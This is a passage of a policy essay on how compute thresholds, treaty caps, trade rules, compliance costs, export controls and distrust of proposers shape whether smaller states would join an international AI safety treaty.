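The models are a better guide than the allocations. The Indian government has unveiled EKA-1, which has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP if it uses all its parameters for every token, which is roughly an eighth of the European threshold. Kumari reports that Sarvam also plans a model with a trillion parameters. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^25 FLOP if it used every parameter for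 each token, but only 3 × 10^24 if it used 50 billion of them, as many large models now do. An Indian company may therefore cross the threshold soon, though it could build a very large model without doing so.

### Why better training methods help some latecomers escape

Latecomers catch up because algorithms improve as well as because chips get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes between hardware that performs more operations per dollar and algorithms that get more performance out of each operation. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between three and 60 each year. The compute needed would fall to a tenth of the original amount in about 2.1 years at a factor of three, about 1.3 years at a factor of six, and less than seven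 months at a factor of 60.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two results of this progress. A given level of performance becomes affordable to more developers (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Under a fixed threshold, a laboratory that only wants to match what the leaders could do when the rule was written needs less compute every year, and before long the rule won't apply to it. A laboratory that uses the full 10^25 FLOP will be bound, but its model will be much better than the ones the rule was meant for.

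The four-step objection does not apply to the first of these laboratories. A fixed threshold therefore burdens latecomers less than critics suggest, unless they want to compete near the frontier. For the same reason, it becomes less effective at identifying dangerous models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

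### How different thresholds treat a latecomer

Suppose lawmakers set a threshold at 10^25 FLOP because leading developers used that much compute to reach a worrying capability. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a laboratory elsewhere can reach that capability about two years later with 10^24 FLOP, which costs around $1.4 million in chip time. A more ambitious laboratory that uses slightly more than 10^25 FLOP would exceed the threshold.

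| Type of threshold | Level after 2.1 years | Laboratory that reaches K with 10^24 FLOP | Laboratory that spends just over 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute | 10^25 FLOP | Rule does not apply | Rule applies |
| Rising compute | For example, 10^26 FLOP | Rule does not apply | Rule does not apply |
| Falling compute | Just under 10^24 FLOP | Rule applies | Rule applies |
| Capability | K | Rule applies | Rule applies |

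A rising compute threshold suits latecomers best because it goes up as the leading developers use more compute. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says that regulators intend the threshold of 10^26 FLOP to rise so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. Barnett, by contrast, argues that governments must lower the threshold if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute. A laboratory that was far below the threshold when its government joined could then come under the rule without buying more chips.

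A capability threshold looks the fairest because it places the same duty on anyone whose model poses the same danger. But it gives latecomers no relief as K becomes cheap and familiar. Regulators could use it to decide which models need more checks before release, but they couldn't reliably use it to decide who may start training, because, as Belfield points out, developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

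### Caps, and who can change them

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give figures for compute. Their limits on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The highest limit would hardly affect a country with India's resources for now, but the lowest already would.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the lowest limit and would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. EKA-1 would have slightly exceeded it. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and either country's inspectors could refuse. An average Indian project that put all its hours into one training run would need this approval.

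Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Their draft would let people keep using such models but ban new ones on the same scale. American and Chinese companies could go on selling models that an Indian laboratory could not legally match. Whatever the motive, this comes very close to denying latecomers the path the leaders took. But the leaders would also have to stop training at the scale where they are strongest, a much bigger immediate sacrifice than India's. Latecomers could also run the many existing models whose developers have published the weights.

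The limit could also change after a state has joined. Under the draft, a technical body proposes changes to the thresholds, and the United States and China, the first members of its executive council, can each veto them. In an emergency, the body's director can change a threshold immediately for 30 days. The council could admit other states later, but the draft doesn't guarantee any particular state a seat. A government that accepted a limit of 10^24 FLOP might therefore end up with one of 10^23 without having had a vote. A training run of 10^23 FLOP costs only about $140,000 in chip time.

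For a smaller state, this lack of a vote may be a larger loss than the initial limit. *The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026) describes a similar problem across AI governance, in which states that will probably never host a frontier laboratory have to choose between approaches designed by others.

### Trade rules that restrict inspection

International rules can also stop a government from regulating AI as strictly as it might want to. Several trade agreements forbid their members to make foreign companies hand over source code, the human-readable text of a program, as a condition of selling their software. Technology companies wanted this protection because they feared governments would pass their code to local rivals.

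The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which took effect in 2020, also protects algorithms expressed in source code. Article 19.16 still lets a regulator demand code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, whose members include Chile, Malaysia, Peru and Vietnam, has a similar clause that covers only mass-market software and excludes critical infrastructure. That clause has no exception for regulators' investigations, so a government that needed one would have to rely on the treaty's general exceptions.

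These clauses still allow a lot of safety work. An evaluator can test a model by sending it questions and studying the answers, without seeing the code. It is also unclear whether a model's weights, which are long lists of numbers, count as source code. Routine demands for code are riskier. If Mexico required every foreign developer to submit its training code before selling a model, an American company could argue that a standing requirement is not a "specific" inspection.

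An AI safety treaty might require governments to make such a demand. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require them to report all the training code for runs above 10^22 FLOP, including runs by foreign companies on their territory. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a later treaty on the same subject generally prevails between states that belong to both. But if Mexico joined the AI treaty and the United States did not, Mexico would still be bound by its trade agreement obligations to the United States, whose developers are the ones Mexico would most want to inspect.

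Rich governments have protected their own freedom to set policy on access to source code. The EU's AI Act lets authorities see the source code of a high-risk system when other ways of checking it have proved insufficient. In October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for rules limiting governments' access to source code in WTO talks on digital trade, saying that it wanted to leave "policy space" for debates at home. Mexico and Peru had already accepted such rules by then. An AI treaty with a clear right to inspect foreign models could widen these two countries' policy choices, provided the United States joined it.

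### What review dates, exits and guarantees can offer

Review dates would let a treaty adjust as latecomers catch up. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a draft by Miotti and Wasil under which member states would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

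The value of a review to a smaller state depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the limit then expires, the state has some bargaining power, because others need its consent to renew it. If the limit continues until every major power agrees to change it, the state gets an annual meeting but little bargaining power. Safety advocates prefer a limit that continues. Finke explains that developers who expect a limit to expire can spend its last years preparing for a rapid expansion, and that with a fixed date, everyone with a commercial interest knows when to lobby.

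Exit clauses offer a government more certainty, since it can withdraw without persuading anyone. Finke notes that under the Vienna Convention a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty with no withdrawal clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it. Several arms control treaties let a party leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other parties still dispute whether it was valid.

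The danger is that a state could build up its chips and skills as a member and then leave. Finke suggests requiring four months' notice of withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. A state with 3,000 modern chips would need a little over three more months to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, so other countries would have roughly seven months to respond. That might be enough for diplomacy, but it is a short time to build defences against a dangerous model.

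A smaller state has its own reason to doubt the value of an exit clause. The draft by Scher and colleagues would deny AI chips to states outside the agreement, so a country that left could be legally free to train large models but lose its supply of the chips it needs to do so. The right to leave is therefore worth much less to India than to a country that makes its own chips.

Rising thresholds answer the policy-space objection most directly, but they also face the strongest objection on safety grounds. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after the leading developers have moved on to better models, and by then many more laboratories will be able to build one like it. Years of experience might show that a capability is harmless, or better defences might make it so. A threshold that rises only on such evidence would be much easier to defend than one that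 rises automatically, but latecomers would again depend on whoever judges the evidence.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states a guaranteed right to peaceful use of nuclear energy. Scher and colleagues borrow some of its language for their preamble and allow exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. These exemptions are permissions rather than rights, because the technical body grants each one and the United States or China can veto it.

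A stronger guarantee would be risky because a general model has no fixed purpose. A laboratory could train one for hospitals, and someone else could then adapt it for an attack. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, such adaptation typically takes less than one per cent of the original training compute. Barnett adds that a model that needs 10,000 or more chips to train can run on only a few, and that inspectors may never be able to confirm that a developer has deleted every copy. States could safely guarantee access to existing models that tests have shown to be safe, and the freedom to train narrow models for medicine or farming. Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model would probably fall outside such a guarantee.

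## What compliance would cost a smaller state

Losing policy choices may not affect a government for years, but compliance costs, the C in the participation condition, begin as soon as the rules apply, even in a country where nobody trains a large model. These costs depend mostly on how much a government has to build itself and how much it can postpone until it has something to supervise.

### What a government would have to build

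Duties on training, territory and deployment draw on the same six things in different proportions.

| What the state needs | Duties that need it | How the cost behaves |
|---|---|---|
| A law that makes the rules binding at home | All three | Fixed |
| An authority to keep registers, collect reports and impose penalties | All three | Mostly fixed |
| Evaluators who can test models and systems | Training and deployment | Fixed for the first team, then grows with the number of systems |
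| An incident desk | Mainly territory | Fixed until reports become frequent |
| Inspectors with a legal right of access | Training and territory | Grows with the number of sites |
| Staff for international meetings | All three | Fixed |

Writing a right of access into law costs almost nothing, but evaluators can do little without it. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes how Amnesty International tried to audit a system that matches government records in the Indian state of Telangana. Amnesty had money and skilled staff but couldn't get access to the system, so it published its method and its human rights findings instead. A small country's regulator would probably do no better with a foreign developer that had no legal duty to cooperate.

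Keeping one person on duty at an incident desk for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or five or six once holidays and illness are included. Investigating incident reports costs far more. In its October 2026 budget, the British government set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). A state that only had to pass reports on to an international body could spend a tiny fraction of that.

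Attending meetings takes officials whom small governments can't easily spare. In 1997, industrial countries had an average of 6.8 officials following the WTO's work in Geneva, while developing countries had 3.5, according to the IMF (1999). An AI treaty would add its own conference on top of the UN's annual Dialogue. Zambia has already said that poorer countries lack the resources to attend the Dialogue properly.

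Few governments have all six things in place. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, used public information to assess 24 countries. Sixteen had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only seven had them for resources and the capacity to carry out policy. Six had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and six for registering AI systems and auditing their activity. The sample included high-income countries, which were better prepared overall, so the typical smaller state is probably less prepared than the sample as a whole.

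### Why fixed costs weigh most on small administrations

Suppose the law, the authority, a first team of evaluators, the incident desk and travel cost a state $2 million a year, and inspections add $100,000 for each registered data centre. A state with 40 centres would pay $6 million, or $150,000 per centre. A state with one would pay $2.1 million, and a state with none would still pay $2 million. The figures are invented, but any rule that requires every member to set up the same offices will cost more per centre in states with fewer centres.

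Evaluators are likely to be the most expensive part of that fixed cost. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before and after release, has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. DSIT, the department that runs it, had planned to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The government announced an additional £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

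Other institutes operate on much less money. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the budget of the equivalent American agency at $10 million a year. Singapore's institute began as a university centre with S$50 million (about £29 million at the exchange rate The Straits Times used) to cover several years' work. India's institute, announced in January 2025, relies on universities and other partners for much of its research.

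Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven institutes in the international network, with an average budget of $10 million and staffs of a few dozen. This can hardly be a true average, because the eleven would then spend $110 million in total, and Britain alone would account for more than three-quarters of it. The figure is more useful as a rough guide to what a modest institute costs.

Most governments have not chosen to pay for even a modest institute. The AI Security Institute (2026) listed the network's members as the EU and nine of the UN's 193 member states: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China also have institutes but are not on the list, so the full count is higher, though still a small minority. Brazil, one of the largest developing economies, plans to spend about $4.25 billion on AI by 2028. According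 to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, less than half of one per cent of that will go to oversight, which is at most $21 million over several years.

People at Eticas, an organisation that audits AI systems, argue that the main obstacle is money, because skilled evaluators appear once somebody requires evaluations and pays for them. Eticas would benefit if funders agreed, but there is some evidence for the argument. With support from a German development programme, Eticas assessed 13 AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region between 2022 and 2026, including a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a tool for estimating coffee yields in Uganda. The programme published the method, so a new team only has to pay to apply it. However, these were light assessments of willing developers, and much easier than testing whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

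### What trade rules cost poorer countries

The best-known attempt to estimate the cost of this kind of obligation is *Implementation of Uruguay Round commitments* (Finger and Schuler, 1999), which drew on the World Bank's experience with reform projects. The Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that created the WTO, committed developing countries to cut tariffs and to reform large parts of their domestic regulation. A minister can cut a tariff with a signature, but new regulation requires equipment, trained people and working institutions.

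*The WTO's Special Burden on Less Developed Countries* (Finger 2000) gives some of the costs of complying with three of the six WTO agreements that required domestic reforms. These three cover customs valuation, intellectual property, and sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which protect food safety and the health of animals and plants. Argentina spent more than $80 million on plant and animal health so that richer countries would accept its food exports. Hungary spent more than $40 million on cleaner slaughterhouses alone, and Mexico spent more than $30 million on intellectual property law and enforcement. Customs reform had about 16 elements, each of which could cost more than $2.5 million.

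The total for the three agreements was $150 million. That was more than a year's development budget in eight of the 12 least developed countries for which Finger and Schuler could find a figure, though it was a one-off investment. The total is a rough estimate based on projects in more advanced developing countries. They may have reached it by adding Argentina's $80 million, Mexico's $30 million and $40 million for the customs elements, which come to exactly $150 million. Finger warned that the poorest countries could pay more because they would start further behind. They could also pay less, since few of them had a meat industry like Argentina's to bring up to standard.

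Finger's complaint about priorities doesn't depend on the exact total. He thought the money would be a bad investment for 80 or 90 of the WTO's 109 developing and transition members, and that basic education, especially for girls, would bring a much better return. Even within customs, the rules addressed the wrong problem. They dealt with how officials value goods, while some border posts had no electricity or telephone. At Eastern European crossings where trucks waited eight to 12 hours, local people asked first for toilets.

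An AI treaty could repeat this mistake by making every member pay for frontier evaluation first. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 independent audits and assessments published over ten years on AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Eticas audited one that scores 3.9 million children for risk. Among the children whom the authorities separated from their families, the audit found that the algorithm had rated about one in four as safe. A government with ten evaluators might reasonably assign all of them to systems like that.

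Governments break trade rules when complying costs more than they are willing to pay. By Finger's estimate, 80 or 90 members were in breach of the three agreements on 1 January 2000. Poorer countries had accepted binding obligations in return for technical help that rich countries had offered but were not bound to give. Such breaches would do more damage in an AI treaty than in a customs agreement, because other members might rely on a register of data centres that nobody was maintaining.

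*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) argues the opposite, that poorer countries should see spending on safety as an investment. It cites a 2022 ransomware attack that hit more than 20 of Costa Rica's government agencies and cost the country about 2.4 per cent of its annual GDP. Some of the paper's figures need care, since it also equates $4.12 billion with a tenth of African GDP, when a tenth would be far more. The Costa Rican attack is a good reason for a government to spend on its own security, but a weaker reason to accept a treaty, because Costa Rica can protect its networks without one and no test of a frontier model would have stopped the attack.

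Their argument does affect how a government should count C. If Costa Rica needs an incident desk anyway, the treaty adds only the cost of reporting to other countries. Compliance is therefore cheapest where the treaty requires offices that a government already wants.

### Suspending duties where there is little to inspect

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with a similar problem in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, but many of them have almost nothing to inspect. The IAEA therefore offered them a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed inspection duties. A state qualified if it had no nuclear material in a reactor or similar facility and stayed below set limits, such as one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium. About a hundred states have such a protocol. They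 remain bound by the treaty, and the suspended duties return if they exceed the limits.

The original protocol had a serious weakness, because inspectors had no practical way to check that a state's nuclear material was below the limits. The state didn't have to file an initial report of its material, and it didn't have to hand over a new facility's design until six months before nuclear material arrived there. In 2005 the IAEA's board changed the standard text. Under the new text, states have to file the initial report, accept inspections and give notice as soon as they decide to build a facility, and those with a facility planned or built no longer qualify. But the change needed each state's agreement, and some kept the old text for years. Saudi Arabia kept it until the end of 2024, while it was building a research reactor in Riyadh.

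An AI treaty could apply the same idea to data centres. Take an imaginary state of two million people with no data centre above a threshold of 3,000 advanced chips. A flat rule gives every member the same duties, while a scaled rule suspends most of them until the state crosses the threshold. If each post costs $50,000 a year, the bill might look like this:

| Item | Flat rule | Scaled rule |
|---|---|---|
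| Registry and inspection office | 6 posts | None |
| Evaluation team | 12 posts | None |
| Incident desk | 6 posts, at all hours | Shared with the contact office |
| Legal work, reports and meetings | 5 posts | Contact office of 2 posts |
| Computing, travel and other costs | $550,000 | $50,000 |
| Total per year | $2 million | $150,000 |

Under the scaled rule, the contact office would declare once a year that the country has no data centre above the threshold. It could check this fairly cheaply with the electricity companies. Running 3,000 modern chips takes about five megawatts with cooling, and in a small country the power company knows every customer that uses that much. Smaller collections of chips scattered over many buildings would be harder to find, so the treaty would need to let international inspectors visit when they had reason to suspect a violation.

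The savings matter to the decision because R, the harm the state avoids through its own membership, is close to zero in such a country. Offers and pressure would have to make up for $2 million a year under the flat rule but only $150,000 under the scaled rule, in addition to the government's lost policy choices. The difference would matter much less to India and Brazil, since both would soon have something above the threshold and could afford the fixed costs anyway.

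A scaled rule would need a better trigger than the original nuclear one. Builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, so a state that gave notice six months before the chips arrived could be reporting a project it hadn't begun. Waiting until the chips were running would be far too late. Notice should be due when a government approves the site or the power connection. The suspended duties would then resume before the chips arrived, and the government could charge the operator for the inspections.

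Duties on deployment don't fit this design well. A country with no large data centre may still use AI in hospitals, courts and welfare offices, and the work of checking those systems grows with their number. A scaled rule could start with the few uses that affect people most and add others later.

### Tying duties to time and help

When WTO members negotiated new rules on customs procedures, they agreed in 2004 that the talks would have to address costs. Finger and Wilson's *Implementing a WTO Agreement on Trade Facilitation* connects the talks to a widespread view that the Uruguay Round had left developing countries with an unusually severe "implementation problem". At a 2003 ministerial meeting in Cancún, several of these countries had hesitated to commit because they didn't know what the reforms would cost. The OECD recalls that unrealistic figures circulated there because reliable data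 was lacking.

The result was the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which entered into force in 2017. It lets each developing country sort the agreement's provisions into three categories:

- Category A covers what the country will do when the agreement takes effect, or a year later if it is one of the least developed.
- Category B covers what it will do after a period that it sets itself.
- Category C covers what it will do after such a period and once it has received help to build the necessary capacity.

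If a country still lacks that capacity, it doesn't have to carry out the provision until it has acquired it, and a group of experts can examine the case. This corrects the imbalance that Finger criticised. The agreement doesn't oblige any rich country to pay a particular sum, but a poorer country that gets no help can delay compliance until it has the capacity.

The design makes costs easier to accept but doesn't remove them. Donors committed $363 million to simpler border procedures in 2016, five times the average for 2002 to 2005, and most of it went to the least developed countries, according to the OECD. Nepal's customs reform plan for 2017 to 2021, which followed the agreement's timetable, had an estimated cost of $94 million. The Asian Development Bank notes that the government committed $52 million of its own, which is more than half of the estimated cost.

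Slow customs reform mostly hurts the country that delays it and the traders who use its ports. A delay in registering large data centres could affect everyone, because a developer could build in a country that had put registration in Category C and was still waiting for a donor. Negotiators could safely allow such delays for a national evaluation team or for assessments of public-sector AI, but they should require notice of large data centres from the first day, which a two-person contact office could manage.

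### Sharing evaluators and accepting foreign tests

Governments can also avoid paying for their own evaluation team by using someone else's. Ten states that split the cost of a $10 million institute would pay $1 million each. Six small Caribbean states already share a civil aviation authority. Recognising foreign tests would be cheaper still. A state would accept the report of an approved evaluator abroad and check only that it covered the same version of the model.

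Some of the groundwork exists. The AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for others to use for free. The institute says the institutes' network aims to build "internationally recognised approaches" to measuring advanced AI. The network's members have also carried out joint tests. None of this yet obliges one government to accept another's results.

Recognition of foreign tests makes most sense for dangerous capabilities. A model that can help design a pathogen can do so in Nairobi as well as in London, so there is little point in paying to test for that twice. Recognition works less well for performance in use. Three academic audits that Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite found that commercial AI services that did well on Western benchmarks did much worse with Indian faces and voices. Safeguards may also be weaker in languages the foreign evaluator didn't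 test. A state that relied entirely on foreign tests could therefore miss faults that mainly affect its own people.

A smaller state that relied on a partner for evaluations would also depend on decisions it has no say in. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that Inspect gives its users the ability to evaluate models but not the authority. Britain changed its institute's mandate twice in 15 months and renamed the institute in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". The same paper describes the network's coordination as increasingly nominal after the United States withdrew from joint testing. That may be too pessimistic, since the United States is still a member and its standards agency published the network's shared conclusions on automated evaluation in February 2026. But a country without its own evaluation team would have no replacement if its partner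 stopped cooperating.

A state that relied on the British institute's test results would also be relying on developers' cooperation. The institute gets access to models before release by collaborating with the companies, and as of early 2026 Parliament had passed no law requiring them to submit to evaluation. A treaty could reduce the risk by giving members the right to see full test reports and to request tests in their own languages. It could also let them send a few staff to work in the shared institute, which would leave them with some expertise if the arrangement ended.

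Developing countries want to help set the standards as well as share in the results. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, asks in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) for "Interoperability, not uniformity" and for a substantive part in setting safety approaches and evaluation frameworks. The WTO's food safety rules let a country use its own methods, but at the border it has to prove that they are scientifically sound, and Finger thought that winning approval would be expensive. If an AI treaty worked the same way, Kenya would routinely accept tests from London, while a Kenyan institute would have to pay to prove that its own tests deserved the same treatment.

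## The suspicion that safety rules serve other aims

A government that can afford to comply with a safety rule may still suspect that the rule is a pretext for a commercial or strategic aim. The argument for this suspicion is that a proposer who profits from a rule would propose it whether or not the danger is real, so the proposal is weak evidence of danger.

### How much an offer reveals about the proposer

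Suppose a government thinks a proposer is equally likely to be sincere or self-interested. Sincere proposers would offer a certain rule 60 per cent of the time, since some of them would prefer another remedy. Self-interested ones would offer it 90 per cent of the time, because they profit from it. All these numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule, the government's belief that the proposer is sincere should fall from 50 to 40 per cent once it hears the offer:

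(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40

Now suppose the rule also costs the proposer a lot, for instance by opening its own data centres to foreign inspectors, so that self-interested proposers offer it only 10 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86 per cent. A costly offer can even win over a government that starts out distrustful:

| Belief in sincerity before the offer | After an offer that profits the proposer | After an offer that costs the proposer |
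|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | About 86% |
| 20% | About 14% | 60% |

The pretext argument is easy to take too far. A proposal from a self-interested party gives a government no reason to raise or lower its estimate of the danger, so the government has to look at evidence the proposer doesn't control, such as incidents and independent tests. A leading laboratory can also sincerely fear its own technology while recognizing that strict rules would burden its smaller rivals, which is why some of those rivals accuse it of regulatory capture.

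Because R is close to zero for most smaller states, their decision depends more on whether they trust the proposers than on whether they believe AI is dangerous. What they receive for joining (T) is mostly promises from rich states, and the policy choices they give up (F) depend on how those states use their influence once the treaty is in force. A government convinced that AI is dangerous could still refuse to join because it doesn't trust the other parties.

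### Export controls and revocable access

American policy on chips and models has given smaller states several reasons for distrust. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Kharon, which researches sanctions and trade risks, describes it as a worldwide licensing framework for high-end chips and certain AI models. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. According to Digital Watch's *US scraps Biden AI chip export rule*, Japan and South Korea would have escaped the restrictions, Mexico and Portugal would have faced new limits, and China and Russia would have faced tighter controls. Portugal belongs to NATO and the EU, so even a formal ally could be placed in the middle tier.

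The rule had a plausible security purpose, because smugglers can move chips to China through countries that face no controls. But it would also have limited Mexico's AI industry without requiring proof that Mexico had done anything wrong.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, 48 hours before it would have applied, and said it would negotiate with countries one by one. After a further rule change in January 2026, the law firm Baker McKenzie noted in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* that the government had still not formally rescinded the rule it had dropped.

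That January change made it easier to sell chips to China, the country the controls were mainly supposed to restrain. Until then, officials had presumed that they would deny licences for high-performance chips. They now review applications case by case, under strict conditions, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The change carried out President Trump's promise to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips in exchange for the US government receiving 25 per cent of the revenue. That payment does not make the chips safer. A defender of the policy could say that the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip and that the conditions limit misuse, but neither point explains the payment.

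According to a Fudan University analysis based on press leaks, the Commerce Department was considering another approach in March 2026 that would base licensing on how much computing power a company wanted to buy. In principle, such a rule could treat a large buyer in Mexico like a large buyer in Japan. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without announcing a replacement, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule* (2026). By then, a government planning a data centre had seen three American approaches to chip exports in little more than a year.

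Pax Silica, a coalition the United States has led since December 2025, tries to build AI supply chains without China. Schoemaker describes membership as conditional on geopolitical alignment and says the coalition already decides who may buy computing power. The second claim probably goes too far, because American export licences still legally control the sale of American chips. But a country that wants chips could reasonably conclude that joining would help it get them.

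Access to models has proved less secure than access to chips. In early June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the American developer Anthropic's most advanced models, on national security grounds. Anthropic then cut off both models worldwide without warning (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*). India raised the matter at a Pax Silica summit in Washington later that month. S. Krishnan, the official who led its delegation, said the Americans had assured him that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". He called this "an understanding", which suggests that it was not a written commitment.

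The June order made an American company lose foreign customers, at least for a time, so by the logic of the calculation it is some evidence that the US government's concern was sincere. But an Indian hospital that had built its software on Fable 5 would have lost the model whether or not the concern was sincere. If a treaty offered smaller states access to frontier models in return for accepting safety duties, they would have good reason to discount the offer until someone explained why they couldn't lose access in the same way.

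### The Australia Group

Export controls on chemicals give these governments an older reason to worry that restrictions will continue after they join a treaty. The Australia Group, an informal club of mostly rich countries, has coordinated export licences since 1985 for chemicals and equipment that could be used to make chemical weapons. Under Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, parties may not keep restrictions on one another's peaceful chemical trade that are incompatible with the convention. In 1992, Australia had said on the group's behalf that members would review their controls, with the aim of removing them for parties that fully complied. The convention entered into force in 1997, but the group kept its controls.

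Iran and, for many years, India objected that they had accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections but still faced export controls set by the Australia Group, to which they didn't belong. The group's members reply that Article I of the convention forbids them to help anyone acquire chemical weapons, and that they license exports to meet this duty. The reply has merit, since a country can pass an inspection and still have a company that resells chemicals. India joined the group in 2018, so it may have objected less to export limits than to having no part in setting them.

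Pakistan has made nearly the same complaint about AI. In November 2026, its ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, told the UN Security Council that measures taken in the name of technological security must not be used to block other countries' access to technology, and that all states keep the right to use technology for peaceful purposes, according to a Turkish report, *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*. Yet Pakistan also wants some limits on AI. Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026) reports that Shah demanded restraint on military AI in the same speech, including that nobody use AI to target nuclear command systems.

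### The Security Council session of September 2026

The main positions were presented together on 23 September 2026, when France used its presidency of the Security Council to convene a session on frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the Council's first meeting focused specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI.

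Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global governance of AI, as he had in New Delhi. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that he said American representatives would legislate for Americans and urged other governments to do likewise for their own people. The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes him as saying, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He wanted UN bodies to share best practices for building domestic capacity.

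China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony by keeping a monopoly on technology, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026) reports his claim that forcing countries to choose sides harms the development rights of small and medium-sized states in particular.

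The pretext argument applies to Fu's speech as well. China has companies that compete with American ones for customers in these states, so it would make this accusation whether or not it was true. *China calls for inclusive AI development, rejects pressure to choose sides* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in July another Chinese ambassador, Jia Guide, had told the Geneva Dialogue that countries have the right to choose AI products independently. Fu also said that technology giants should submit to regulation by law, but this would be a small concession for Beijing because it already regulates its own companies tightly.

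Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had a different complaint, about who writes the standards rather than about having any. The Straits Times quotes her as saying that developing countries can't be "mere recipients of standards and norms that they did not adequately participate in shaping".

### What American opposition does to the pretext claim

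The American government rejects binding global AI rules, so it is hard to argue that it is currently promoting a safety treaty as a pretext for locking in its lead. If such rules would lock in that lead, a self-interested government should support them. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else and would stay there, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, and he promised not to stifle the industry's growth. His government apparently expects global rules to hold American companies back.

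Despite its opposition, the export controls and the June order remain open to the same suspicion. A government that wanted to use security measures for strategic gain would have good reason to avoid a treaty, because other members could ask it to justify those measures. Trump has also called AI risks a "hoax". He seems to have meant predictions of human extinction, while export officials worry about more ordinary misuse. But a foreign minister who hears that the risks are a hoax, and also that Fable 5 is too dangerous for her country's citizens, will struggle to accept both claims as sincere.

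American policy could also change again. One administration issued worldwide chip controls, and the next dropped them four months later. A treaty might last for decades, so a smaller state deciding whether to join has to consider what a future American government with a different view of global rules might do with it.

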